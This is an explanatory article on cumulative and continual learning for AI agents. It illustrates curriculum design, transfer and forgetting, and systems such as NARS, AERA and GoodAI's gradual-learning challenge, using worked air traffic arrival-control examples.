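# Cumulative learning and curriculum design for general-purpose AI agents, and whether their behaviour can be trusted

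## What it means for a machine to learn many tasks over time

Cumulative learning is the continual addition of new knowledge to one body of knowledge, so that what a learner already knows helps it learn new things and is not lost in the process. People learn most occupations this way. Machines have usually been trained for one job and then put to work with no further training. This is a problem when a machine has to handle many kinds of work in a changing world, because nobody can list in advance everything it will need to know.

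In air traffic control, for example, an arrivals controller has to make sure that aircraft reach the runway with enough time between them. *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) splits a simplified version of this job into skills that a machine could learn one after another. The machine would first learn to predict when each aircraft will land from its distance and speed. It would then learn to spot conflicts, defined here as pairs of aircraft that would land within a minute of each other, and finally to resolve a conflict by telling one aircraft to fly 10% faster or slower.

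Suppose one aircraft is 60 kilometres out and another 63, both flying at 6 kilometres a minute. They will land after 10 and 10.5 minutes, so the trainee has a conflict to resolve. If the leading aircraft speeds up by 10%, it lands after about 9.1 minutes and the gap widens to 1.4 minutes, but it may now be too close to the aircraft landing ahead of it. To check, the trainee must predict an arrival time and compare it with another, which it already knows how to do. A trainee without those skills would have to learn to predict arrival times, compare them and resolve conflicts all at once, from a mix of landings and near misses.

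A programmer could write the rules for a task this simple by hand, since they involve little more than a division and a subtraction. Learning becomes worthwhile when the task includes wind, rain, noisy readings and refused instructions, and Bieger and Thórisson proposed adding such complications gradually.

### Agents, tasks and rewards

An agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and succeeds or fails depending on the results. A task is a goal together with the environment in which the agent must reach it and a way to judge success. The definition includes the environment because much of the difficulty depends on it. Spacing out aircraft in a gale has the same goal as on a calm day, but it is hardly the same task. In work towards a general theory of tasks, Thórisson and co-authors call the combination a "task-environment".

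The boundary between tasks is less clear than the definition suggests. In *Cumulative Learning*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Rafael Nadal is a different task from playing against Roger Federer, and raise the same question about doubles and squash. They use these cases to argue against the common machine learning practice of telling the system when a new task starts. An agent at work isn't told this, so it has to recognise for itself which of its old knowledge applies.

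Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error using a reward, which is a number that scores an outcome. In the simplified arrival task, the machine receives 10 for every aircraft that lands and loses 1,000 whenever two land within a minute of each other, so a single conflict cancels a hundred landings. The machine tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The main alternative, supervised learning, would have the machine copy the recorded decisions of human controllers, assuming those decisions were right. Reinforcement learning needs no such record and can produce behaviour better than any human's. But somebody has to write a scoring function that captures what controllers want, because the machine will learn whatever that function rewards.

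A curriculum is a chosen selection and order of training tasks, usually meant to make the later ones easier to learn. For arrival times, Bieger and Thórisson planned to start with no wind or rain, then introduce wind alone and rain alone, and only then combine everything. They expected this to be faster than starting with the full range of weather, but had not shown it experimentally. They also saw a practical advantage, because a half-trained system could already handle the calm-weather cases and pass the rest to a human.

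### Transfer and forgetting

Tasks learned in sequence can affect each other. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks learned later. It is positive if, for example, practice at predicting arrival times shortens the time a trainee needs to learn conflict-spotting. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on tasks learned earlier. Resolving conflicts might improve the trainee's predictions, because it shows how a change of speed affects a landing time, but it might also make them worse.

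Neural networks commonly get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs improve. Old and new tasks share the same weights, so training on a new task can overwrite what the old tasks relied on if nothing in the procedure protects them. A network that trains for a long time only on windy arrivals may get worse at calm ones. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Thórisson and colleagues described backward transfer, the effect of new learning on old tasks, as typically "extremely negative" in much of machine learning.

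To limit forgetting, engineers can freeze the weights that matter for old tasks, but this leaves less room for new ones. They can also keep the old training data and rehearse it, but this takes more and more storage and time. Some forgetting is desirable, because memory is finite and knowledge goes out of date. If the authorities raise the minimum gap between landings from one minute to two, an air traffic controller who keeps applying the old rule is a danger. A good learner must therefore give up beliefs that turn out to be wrong while keeping related skills.

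### Cumulative learning and its relatives

Several research fields study parts of this problem. Multitask learning means learning more than one task, and in its classic form the tasks are fixed beforehand and learned together. Transfer learning uses knowledge from one task to learn another faster or better, and is usually judged by performance on the new task, regardless of what happens to performance on the old one. Lifelong learning and continual learning, which many authors treat as synonyms, concern a sequence of tasks that may continue for as long as the system operates. Online learning means updating as each piece of data arrives, without many repeated passes over the data. Curriculum learning concerns the order in which a teacher presents the material, and can be combined with any of the others.

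Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, treat multitask, online, lifelong and transfer learning as components of cumulative learning, together with the ability to learn from very few examples. To learn cumulatively, one system must do all of this at once and merge new information with what it already knows. By that standard, a system that learns many skills but stores each one separately, as many would, has done little cumulative learning.

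The demanding version of cumulative learning, in which a system must merge its knowledge into one body, comes from a small group of researchers working on general-purpose AI. Most recent experiments with language models are called continual learning and use a weaker standard, typically that performance improves over a series of tasks without old abilities collapsing. Their results are relevant to cumulative learning, but a good score does not show that the system has merged its knowledge.

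### Weights and stored state

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To act as an agent, it needs additional software, usually called a harness. The harness assembles the text the model works from (its context), carries out the actions the model writes, and keeps notes from one job to the next. Such an agent can therefore store what it learns in two places, the network and the notes.

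Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a test of agents on connected professional assignments, use a notation that covers both:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the learner retains outside them, such as notes, saved procedures or stored examples. The experience e is the information available to learn from, including training examples, records of actions and their results, rewards, and corrections from a person. U is the update procedure, and primes mark the updated values.

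Suppose e is a week of predicted and actual landing times. An engineer could run a training procedure that adjusts θ to make the predictions more accurate, and leave s unchanged. Or the harness could store a note in s that aircraft from the north arrive two minutes late in a strong headwind, and add it to the model's context when the wind is strong again. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the update is (θ, s′) = U(θ, s, e). A system can also change both, for instance by keeping old examples in s and rehearsing them while it trains θ. A curriculum controls which e is given to U and when.

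The notation also helps show what does not count as learning. A model that spends longer on a hard problem may answer it better, but if it retains nothing afterwards, θ and s are unchanged and it starts the next problem from the same place. Changes in the outside world are not part of s either. An agent that returns to a half-finished spreadsheet has less work left to do but may be no more skilled than before.

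Most deployed language-model agents change only s. *PATH-Bench* (2026), another test of agents over long sequences of tasks, explains that frequent updates to a large model's weights are costly and may destabilise its general abilities. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, all 17 combinations of model and harness ran with frozen weights, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical work on continual learning, by contrast, assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold the result, and that the updates come from gradient-based training, which computes how each weight should move to reduce the error. An agent that writes itself a note during a job breaks all three assumptions.

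*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. A coding agent repairs programs, receives feedback and revises a written skill, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. The harness stores the skill and retrieves it for similar repairs. The model's weights never change, so new learning cannot overwrite them, but tasks can still interfere with each other. Through a shared memory, a rule the agent learned from one kind of bug can enter the instructions for another kind, where it may do harm.

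A person can read and delete an agent's stored notes, which matters for trust. A change spread over billions of weights is much harder to inspect, although an operator can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Tests have rarely compared how much agents learn from notes and from training on the same scale. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does this with visual puzzles in which the solver must work out, from a few demonstrations, the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The same rule returns after a gap with a new grid, so the solver can't reuse a stored answer. At the end, the experimenters freeze the learner and test it on both familiar and unfamiliar rules, which separates remembering a skill from getting better at learning new ones.

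### From the child machine to agents that save their skills

The idea of educating a machine is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, engineers should program something like a child's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teach it. Rewards and punishments would be only part of the teaching, because their number limits how much information they can convey. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how badly new training could overwrite what a neural network had already learned. Mark Ring's 1994 thesis on continual learning and a 1995 paper on lifelong robot learning by Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell set out the larger aim of accumulating knowledge so that earlier learning makes later learning easier. Around 2016 and 2017 several groups devised ways to protect old skills in the much larger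 networks of that period. In 2020, work on large language models showed that a model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, with no change to its weights. From 2023, agents such as Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, began to save and reuse skills they had worked out.

Researchers since then have worked on two questions. The first is how to produce such learning, including which tasks to teach, in what order, and whether to keep the results in θ, in s or in both. The second is what grounds people have for relying on the resulting agent. Turing saw the difficulty of the second question early. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and that learned processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

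Human controllers are similarly opaque, and aviation has found ways to trust them. Bieger and Thórisson list certification, regular evaluations, retraining courses, limits on working hours and colleagues who notice odd behaviour. These measures are difficult to apply to a machine because a test result describes the θ and s it had on the day of the test, and every later update replaces at least one of them. An examiner therefore also has to establish how much the machine can change before the result stops applying.

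## Why a generally intelligent machine is said to need cumulative learning

Because later learning can make a test result out of date, the case for letting a machine go on learning at work has to be a strong one. Thórisson and colleagues made that case in 2019 for machines meant to be generally intelligent, that is, able to learn a wide range of tasks in many environments. Written out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

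1. A learner in the physical world can't be in several places at once, so its experience arrives a piece at a time.
2. It can't know beforehand everything that will matter later. If it could, it would hardly need to learn.
3. Its time, energy, memory and computing speed are limited, so it can neither keep everything nor rethink everything whenever something new arrives.
4. Knowledge merged into one general body takes up less room and works better than the same knowledge kept in separate stores.
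5. Therefore it must learn in increments throughout its working life, and merge the new with the old.

The premises about place, foresight and resources describe the learner's circumstances and are hard to dispute for an animal. The premise about merging knowledge is an engineering claim. Thórisson and colleagues write that a learner which merges its knowledge will "always be more parsimonious, and thus more effective", but they offer no experimental support.

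Thórisson (2021) later made the point about foresight more formally in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*. If the number of things and relations in a world approaches infinity, and a learner can observe only a tiny fraction of them at any moment, the learner will never meet every combination. An arrivals controller with twenty years' experience still gets new combinations of aircraft, weather and closures.

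### The definition and its dimensions

The short form of the 2019 definition adds two points to the idea of one growing body of knowledge. The new information comes from many contexts, and the merging is recursive, so what the learner has just merged helps it merge the next thing. The longer form lists dimensions in three groups. Thórisson and colleagues count 14 dimensions but label them (a) to (o), which makes 15.

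| Group | Dimensions | Example from arrival control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory management | (a) storing relevant experience; (b) recalling what a problem calls for; (c) removing what is least needed; (d) compression; (e) old-new unification; (f) defeasibility | The trainee replaces ten notes about late aircraft with one rule linking headwind to delay |
| Timing | (g) how many things it can learn at once; (h) how many in succession; (i) how often it accepts new information; (j) how often it merges that information | One system learns from each landing as it happens, while another collects a month of landings and then retrains |
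| Generality | (k) kinds of data it accepts; (l) kinds of knowledge it draws on; (m) transfer to other purposes; (n) learning to learn; (o) inverse defeasibility | What the trainee learned about wind from arrivals also helps it with departures |

Each dimension is a scale. A learner at the bottom of the timing scales learns one thing once and then only applies it. The scales have no units and no threshold for cumulative learning, so they can help compare two learners but can't establish that either one learns cumulatively.

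Thórisson and colleagues think the field has neglected old-new unification more than any other part of cumulative learning. In this process, the learner by default integrates new information with what it already believes, whether or not the two agree. Suppose a trainee believes that heavy jets keep their approach speed in rain, and then sees one slow down. A system that only stores the new case holds two contradictory records, and its next prediction depends on which one it happens to retrieve. Unification requires the system to reconcile them, perhaps by trusting the old belief less or restricting it to light rain.

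Defeasibility means that a learner can replace any belief with one that is more correct, more useful or more detailed, however often the old one has worked. Inverse defeasibility means that new information should also improve what the learner already knows. The learner is better if it can make this improvement using information that is only remotely connected to its existing knowledge. For example, a trainee that understands arrivals better after a week on departures has done something harder than one that needed another week on arrivals.

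The absence of marked task boundaries, which Thórisson and colleagues illustrated with tennis and squash, also leaves a learner no obvious moment to run a separate transfer step or to switch from training to working. Some earlier lifelong learners did switch. Zhang's "perpetual learner", for example, applied its knowledge without learning until it encountered something unexpected, and only then entered a learning phase. An ideal cumulative learner has no such phases. It stores everything in a form that might serve any later task, and selects what is relevant at the moment of use.

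### NARS: reasoning from weighed evidence

The 2019 paper presents two systems, both developed by its authors, as steps towards this ideal. The older is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Its designer, Wang, defines intelligence in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025) as adapting to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats no belief as permanently true. Each belief summarises experience so far, and more experience can revise it.

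Each belief carries two numbers, for which Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives the formulas:

f = w⁺ / w  and  c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part in favour, and k is a constant, usually 1. The frequency f measures how often the statement has held, and the confidence c measures how much evidence f is based on. If three of four aircraft from the north arrived late, the belief that such aircraft are late has f = 0.75 and c = 0.8. If 30 of 40 were late, f is the same but c is about 0.98. A further aircraft that arrives on time lowers f to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.73 in the second, so well-supported beliefs are stable without anyone having to freeze them. The two numbers also distinguish ignorance from disbelief, because a statement the system knows nothing about has c = 0, while one it has found to be false has f = 0 and c above 0.

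*DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) shows the reasoning on very small cases. Brady told a current version of NARS that a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. When asked whether a robin is an animal, the system returned yes with a confidence of 0.81. The rule multiplies the confidences (and the frequencies), so a long chain of inference ends in a weak conclusion.

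The system can also learn to act. Brady's program fed in the events of seeing food, grabbing, and having food, in that order. After two rounds, the system had itself formed the rule that grabbing when food is in sight leads to having food. Brady then gave it the sight of food and the goal of having food, and it reasoned backwards from the goal to the action and grabbed. The system computes an expectation, e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, and acts if e exceeds a threshold. Without any evidence, e is 0.5, and with f = 1 and c = 0.81, it is about 0.9.

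The system is designed to work with limited resources. It keeps adjusting the priorities of its tasks and beliefs, and at each step it works on one with a high priority. It forgets in two ways, by lowering an item's priority to save time or by deleting the item to save space. It may therefore answer the same question better when it has fewer other tasks. Brady notes that plans of several steps may fail, depending on how many reasoning steps the system gets and how it ranks its concepts.

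Tests of NARS as a learner have been small. *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) tested it against Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a simulated taxi and playing Flappy Bird. NARS did better at crossing a frozen lake of 16 or 64 squares, including a slippery version where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Each task had one fixed goal, so the comparison provides little evidence about accumulating skills.

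*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing that. Five learners practised balancing a pole on a moving cart. The experimenters then swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. Even this small change can be very disruptive. In an earlier trial, reported in *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning* (Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding), one reinforcement learner took about four times as long to relearn the task with swapped controls as it had to learn it at first. According to the 2021 abstract, only one of the five, NARS, performed about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at the start, which Eberding and colleagues took as a sign that it had kept its old skill.

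Their own discussion makes this less clear-cut. Two of the four reinforcement learners reached the success mark faster after every swap than in the phase before. NARS was run only five times, compared with 30 for most of the others, and it had an extra action that applied no force. It also did better when it received a signal indicating which controls were in effect. Such a signal marks the boundary between tasks, and a cumulative learner is supposed to do without that.

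Parts of the logic are also unsettled. Xu describes a system that should avoid being hurt by a button. Pressing it is usually harmless but often hurts when a light is on. Programmers have commonly expressed "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Because pressing usually doesn't hurt, the system can conclude that it should press the button, even with the light on. This problem is central for a machine whose main job is to prevent conflicts between aircraft. Xu proposes a separate kind of statement for things to avoid.

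### AERA: small causal models chained at run time

The other system is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues built to control machinery (*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013). Its knowledge consists of many small models, each linking a left-hand pattern to a right-hand one, roughly cause to effect. AERA predicts the right-hand pattern when it observes the left-hand one, and it makes the left-hand pattern a sub-goal when the right-hand one is a goal.

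Suppose the goal is to have a cube at the far end of a table. In one of the system's models, moving a hand that holds an object also moves the object, so the system sets the sub-goal of holding the cube. In another, the grab command leads to holding, so the system issues that command. The system had no existing plan for moving cubes and assembled one from models that are not tied to any particular task. It could reuse the grabbing model for other tasks.

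Each model has a reliability, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of attempts plus one. A model that was right 9 times out of 10 scores 9/11, or about 0.82, and a chain of two such models scores 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. A model that has been right on its only attempt scores 0.5. The system can therefore add new models at any time, and they have little effect on established behaviour until they have made enough correct predictions. It builds a new model when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal it had not predicted it would reach. It then searches recent events for one that might explain the outcome.

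Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, explain why the surviving models should tend to be causal. If one switch turns on both a lamp and a fan, the model "if the lamp is on, the fan is on" predicts correctly, and so does the reverse. But a system that removes the lamp to turn off the fan will find the fan still running. When the system uses its models to achieve goals as well as to make predictions, those that capture only a correlation fail, and the system deletes them. This works only if the system acts on its models, and in 2013 AERA could not devise its own experiments. Nivel and colleagues acknowledged that it had difficulty with hidden causes.

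Nivel and colleagues tested AERA on conversation. It watched two people, represented by animated figures, talk across a table of objects, and then took the place of either one. It started with a few built-in commands, categories and goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". In the first test, one person asked the other to move blocks. After observing 17 turns over about two and a half minutes, AERA could play both roles without error. The second test was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. Learning took about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, and they found no mistakes afterwards. When AERA was the interviewer and a person deliberately gave long answers, it interrupted to keep to the time limit, although it had never encountered that situation.

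This is impressive for a system that began with so little. But the team judged the errors from its own videos, two of the developers were the people in the first test, and the same people took part in both the observation and the trial in the second. Nivel and colleagues said it was too early to tell whether the approach would scale. The project's own list, OpenAERA's *Publications*, runs to 2023, but the only learning demonstrations of AERA in its evaluation section are two 2014 papers on this dialogue work. Thórisson himself wrote in 2021 that machines of this general kind were "still mostly at the theoretical or blueprint stage".

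### The rival: train once on very many tasks

The competing approach does nearly all the learning before deployment. Engineers train one large network on an enormous mixture of tasks and then freeze its weights. Because the tasks are mixed, none comes last and overwrites the others. The network uses the same weights for every task, so it benefits from finding what the tasks have in common. It also learns, from many examples, to pick up a pattern from the earlier part of its input and continue it. Given instructions and a few worked cases in its context, it can do a task nobody trained it for, an ability called in-context learning.

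In 2019 this was mostly a hope. A year later OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could translate, answer questions and use an invented word correctly after reading its definition. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm, and exceeded half the expert score on more than 450 of them. Another DeepMind team reported in 2023 that an agent trained on a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks could work out unfamiliar ones within minutes, about as quickly as people, without changing its weights. No published result from NARS or AERA comes near this breadth.

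These results weaken the 2019 argument at several points. Its premise that a learner can't be in several places at once is true of a person but mostly false of software. A network can train on records from millions of people, and a thousand copies of an agent can work in different places and pool what they find. A designer's inability to foresee which tasks will come up also matters less if the training mixture is so broad that most new tasks are recombinations of old ones.

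The premise that one shared body of knowledge is better than many separate ones supports joint training as well as cumulative learning. Training a single network on everything together also merges knowledge, but does so all at once rather than incrementally.

### Keeping what the job teaches

A frozen network by itself keeps nothing from its work. If an agent finds out that a particular airline's crews are slow to confirm a speed change, and this isn't saved, it has to find it out again the next day. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, wrote that little or no information carries over from one conversation with a language model to the next, and that in fields such as mathematics and science the supply of useful human data is running out. They want agents that learn over years from a continuous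 stream of their own actions and results. Wang went further the same year, stating that even after solving a problem, a system still has insufficient knowledge of it, since new evidence may change the answer.

Silver and Sutton agree with Thórisson and Wang that learning should never stop, but they expect such learning to come from reinforcement learning at large scale. Their argument does not require explicit causal models or a logic of evidence.

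In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that broad training plus in-context learning may achieve most of what is needed without continual learning, although the company was also working on it. A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. That may be enough for a model to learn many jobs, and learning in context avoids the cost and risk of updating the weights.

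But a job can outlast any context. When the context fills up, the harness has to drop something, condense it or save it elsewhere, and the designer again faces the 2019 questions about what to store, recall and forget. A developer can also retrain the network every few months on records of its work. This is still incremental learning, but in large increments, so part of this dispute is about how often merging has to happen. Thórisson and colleagues say that it must be frequent relative to the learner's lifetime, but they don't give a figure. Retraining twice a year might be enough for an agent that checks invoices. An arrivals controller needs to know about this morning's runway closure now, though a note could supply that without retraining.

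Two of the premises still hold. A training set of any size can't contain a procedure that the authorities introduced after the set was compiled, and every machine has finite memory and time. Together these premises establish that a machine doing a long job in a changing world has to retain some of what it learns on the job, but not that it must change its weights or merge each new item into what it already knows as the item arrives.

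A learner that continually merges what it learns into one body of knowledge may do better than a frozen network with good notes and occasional retraining, or notes and a long context may remain enough as skills accumulate. Both views are empirical bets, and the evidence from NARS and AERA is too small in scale to decide between them. A fair test would give both kinds of learner the same long job and the same amount of memory and computing, and measure whether the hundredth skill takes fewer resources to learn than the tenth.

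## Building a curriculum by hand: task analysis and teaching methods

A learner that adds skills one at a time needs somebody, or some program, to decide which skills to teach and in what order. The simplest way is for people who know the job to write the sequence themselves. In their 2018 conference paper, *Task Analysis for Teaching Cumulative Learners*, Bieger and Thórisson called earlier curriculum design for AI "rather ad-hoc". They wanted a procedure that would draw on knowledge of the job, the learning system and teaching in general. Their technical report on arrival control describes this procedure at length. A team grades candidate jobs to see which suit this kind of teaching, then breaks the chosen job into parts.

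### Choosing the job

The grading sheet has ten criteria, each marked out of 10, with a second number for how confident the graders are. Developers, clients and users should fill it in together, roughly at first and again when they know more.

Learnability is how well the available systems could learn the job. The ideal score is 7 or 8, since a 10 would mean that the job is trivial. Decomposability is high when the job splits into many useful subtasks at several levels, and when larger subtasks share smaller ones. Scalable complexity requires that the simplest version of the job is easy and that the difficulty can increase smoothly from there to the real job. Ease of evaluation is 10 if a simple algorithm can judge the result and 0 if the judgement is wholly subjective. The score for data depends partly on whether the records include situations worth teaching, because most traffic on an ordinary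 day is uneventful.

Bieger and Thórisson considered four jobs from air traffic control. These are their grades for three of them:

| Criterion | Arrival control | Keeping aircraft apart in flight | Balancing controllers' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievability within the project | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Learnability | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Teachability | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Decomposability | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Scalable complexity | 9 | 8 | 2 |
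| Definability | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ease of evaluation | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Data availability | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Benefit from machine learning | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Value to the client | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Overall | 8.5 | 8 | 4 |

The graders set the overall grade by judgement rather than by averaging. Arrival control ranked first because it is easy to define and score and can start small, although keeping aircraft apart in flight did better on learnability and decomposability. The graders found arrival control "rather monolithic", and their confidence in its teachability grade was only 2 out of 10. The method relies on decomposition, so testing it on a job that doesn't decompose especially well leaves a curriculum less room to help.

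### Three ways to take it apart

In decision-based decomposition, the analyst lists every decision the job involves. "Decision" here covers predictions, looking things up and updating what the system knows, as well as actions. For each decision, the analyst writes down the input, the output, the method and how to judge the result, then draws a diagram of which decisions use which. If two larger decisions use the same smaller one, the learner has to learn it only once.

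Feature-based decomposition divides up the situations in which the learner makes a single decision, as in the plan to teach arrival times in calm air before wind and rain. Functionality-based decomposition sets the stages by what the people doing the job could use at each one. A system that can only predict landing times might already display them on the controller's screen, and it could later add warnings of conflicts. The order in which new functions enter the workplace needs a separate plan because somebody has to build each display.

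The same divisions help with prototypes. If the learner can't yet do one part, a programmer can write that part by hand and go on teaching the others.

The analysis of realistic arrival control lists about sixteen decisions, such as which conflict to deal with first and whether to grant a pilot's request. Experts can't always say how they make these decisions. The "method" entry for proposing a solution to a conflict, which is central to the job, is "intuition / try random values of speed up or slow down". The simplified version keeps only the whole job and its three parts, prediction, detection and resolution. Even then, programmers supply the loops that go through the aircraft, the pairs of aircraft and the list of conflicts, so the machine doesn't have to learn where to look.

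### One conflict worked through

Suppose four aircraft, P, Q, R and S, are approaching one runway. P will land in 13.0 minutes and S in 19.0. Q is 60 nautical miles out and R is 62, both flying at 240 knots, which is 4 nautical miles a minute.

The system first predicts the missing landing times by dividing distance by speed. Q will land after 60 / 4 = 15.0 minutes and R after 62 / 4 = 15.5. The system then compares neighbouring times. Q and R are half a minute apart, less than the required one minute, so they conflict.

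To resolve a conflict, the system applies the rule that Bieger and Thórisson wrote. It first checks whether speeding up the earlier aircraft would solve the problem without bringing it too close to the one ahead. This fails because at 264 knots Q would land after 13.6 minutes, only 0.6 minutes behind P. The system then checks whether it can slow down the later aircraft without a conflict with the one behind. At 216 knots R would land after 17.2 minutes, 2.2 minutes after Q and 1.8 before S, so the command is "R, slower". If both checks had failed, the rule would have slowed R down anyway.

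With 10 points for a landing and −1,000 for a conflict, the choices involving Q and R work out as follows if the system gives a single command now, or none:

| Command | New landing time | Smallest gap afterwards | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 minutes (Q and R) | −960 |
| Q faster | 13.6 | 0.6 minutes (P and Q) | −960 |
| R faster | 14.1 | 0.9 minutes (R and Q) | −960 |
| Q slower | 16.7 | 1.2 minutes (R and Q) | +40 |
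| R slower | 17.2 | 1.8 minutes (R and S) | +40 |

Slowing Q also works, because R then overtakes it and lands first. The written rule doesn't include this option. Slowing Q is fine in the simplified job, where only landing times count, but in real airspace R would have to pass Q at a safe distance.

### Teaching the parts

With four aircraft, the system has nine possible responses: speed up or slow down any one of them, or give no command. Two responses score +40, six score −960, and one, slowing P, causes two conflicts and scores −1,960. A beginner that tries responses at random mostly sees the same bad score and can't tell a near miss from a useless command. Bieger and colleagues (2014) made the general point in *Raising AI* that when a task requires some skill before the feedback varies at all, a beginner can hardly tell better actions from worse ones. In real arrivals the feedback is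 also slow, because an approach takes at least half an hour, and a safe landing may have nothing to do with the latest command.

Heuristic rewards address this by giving feedback along the way. In chess, only the result of the game matters, but a teacher can also give a few points for capturing a piece. For conflict resolution, Bieger and Thórisson proposed scoring each command by how much it changes the total "badness" of all conflicts. The badness of a pair falls off smoothly near the one-minute limit, so speeding up R, which leaves a gap of 0.9 minutes, can earn a higher score than doing nothing. The teacher must choose these rewards carefully, because a chess program could learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

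Shaping starts with an easy version of a task and makes it gradually harder, as in the sequence from calm air to wind and rain. Bieger and Thórisson connect shaping with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things just beyond what a learner can already do. Lessons below that range waste time, and lessons above it only confuse the learner.

In part-task training, the learner practises the components of a job separately before combining them. This reduces the number of combinations the learner has to explore and lets the teacher give a different kind of feedback on each part. For example, the teacher can mark a predicted landing time by its error in minutes, provided nobody changed the aircraft's speed after the prediction, and can mark a detected conflict as right or wrong.

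Demonstration means showing the learner what to do, for example by giving it this traffic picture with a controller's answer, "R, slower". Bieger and Thórisson list it among several methods, including coaching and explanation, that they did not intend to test in the project.

Combining their weather sequence with the dependencies between the decisions gives a timetable like this:

| Lesson | Conditions | Example | Feedback |
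|---|---|---|---|
| Predict landing times | Calm | Q, 60 miles at 240 knots: 15.0 minutes | Error in minutes |
| Predict landing times | Wind only; rain only; then both | Q in a 20-knot headwind: 16.4 minutes | Error in minutes |
| Detect conflicts | None needed | 15.0 and 15.5: conflict | Right or wrong |
| Resolve conflicts | Calm, then weather | Slow R | Change in total badness |
| Whole job | Calm, then weather | All four aircraft | +10 and −1,000 |

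Conflict detection needs no weather lessons, because its input is a pair of predicted landing times that already account for the wind. Resolving conflicts does require them, because a 10% change in airspeed shifts the landing time by a different amount in a headwind.

The same lessons could also follow a different order, in which the learner masters all three parts in calm air before it meets any wind. That would produce a usable calm-weather assistant sooner, but the learner would have to return to prediction later, when new training might damage what it already does well. The decomposition establishes that prediction comes before resolution, but not whether bad weather should be introduced before or after resolution.

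### GoodAI's school and its examination

GoodAI, a company in Prague, wanted a curriculum for general intelligence rather than for a particular job. Marek Rosa, the head of a video game studio, started the company in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treat intelligence as a search for solutions, and count as a skill anything that narrows the search. They give the example of a newborn who has to get to an airport. The child has almost no chance of finding the way by trial and error, but has a much better chance after learning to crawl and then to walk.

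The company's School for AI was a plan to teach such skills in a simulated visual world with simplified physics and a simple language. Lessons would progress from the basic rules of this world to the point where the system could learn on its own. Rosa and Feyereisl consider a curriculum good if it reaches that point quickly, is no more complex than necessary and leaves few skills for programmers to build in. GoodAI's web page *School for AI* adds that the curriculum should take little effort to create. These aims conflict, because somebody has to teach whatever programmers don't build in. The developers also found it slow and difficult to specify a task for a system that shared no language with them, so they made teaching it one an early priority.

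Rosa and Feyereisl hoped that gradual teaching would make a system's behaviour easier to control. Given a new goal, a system that has been taught skills is likely to use them before it invents something unexpected, just as a child who can walk and open doors will use those skills to get to the airport. The drawback they saw is that the child might never discover flying, even if it were possible and better, because walking always works. They offered no experiment on either point.

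In February 2017 GoodAI turned the central ability, which it called gradual learning, into a public competition named the General AI Challenge, with $50,000 in prizes for the first round. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, defined gradual learning by counting steps. Let ρ(α, T) be the number of steps that agent α needs to solve task T, and let α₁₂ be the same agent after it has learned tasks 1 and 2. Gradual learning then requires

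ρ(α₁₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃)

so that the agent solves task 3 in fewer steps than it would without the earlier tasks. To rule out catastrophic forgetting, they also required

ρ(α₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c · ρ(α₁₂, T₂)

where c is a constant that belongs to the agent. After learning task 3, the agent may need at most c times as many steps to solve task 2 again. The definition puts no upper limit on c, so it doesn't settle how much forgetting is too much. Feyereisl and colleagues also acknowledged that an agent can satisfy the first inequality without truly learning gradually. The earlier tasks might, for instance, only have made it familiar with the format.

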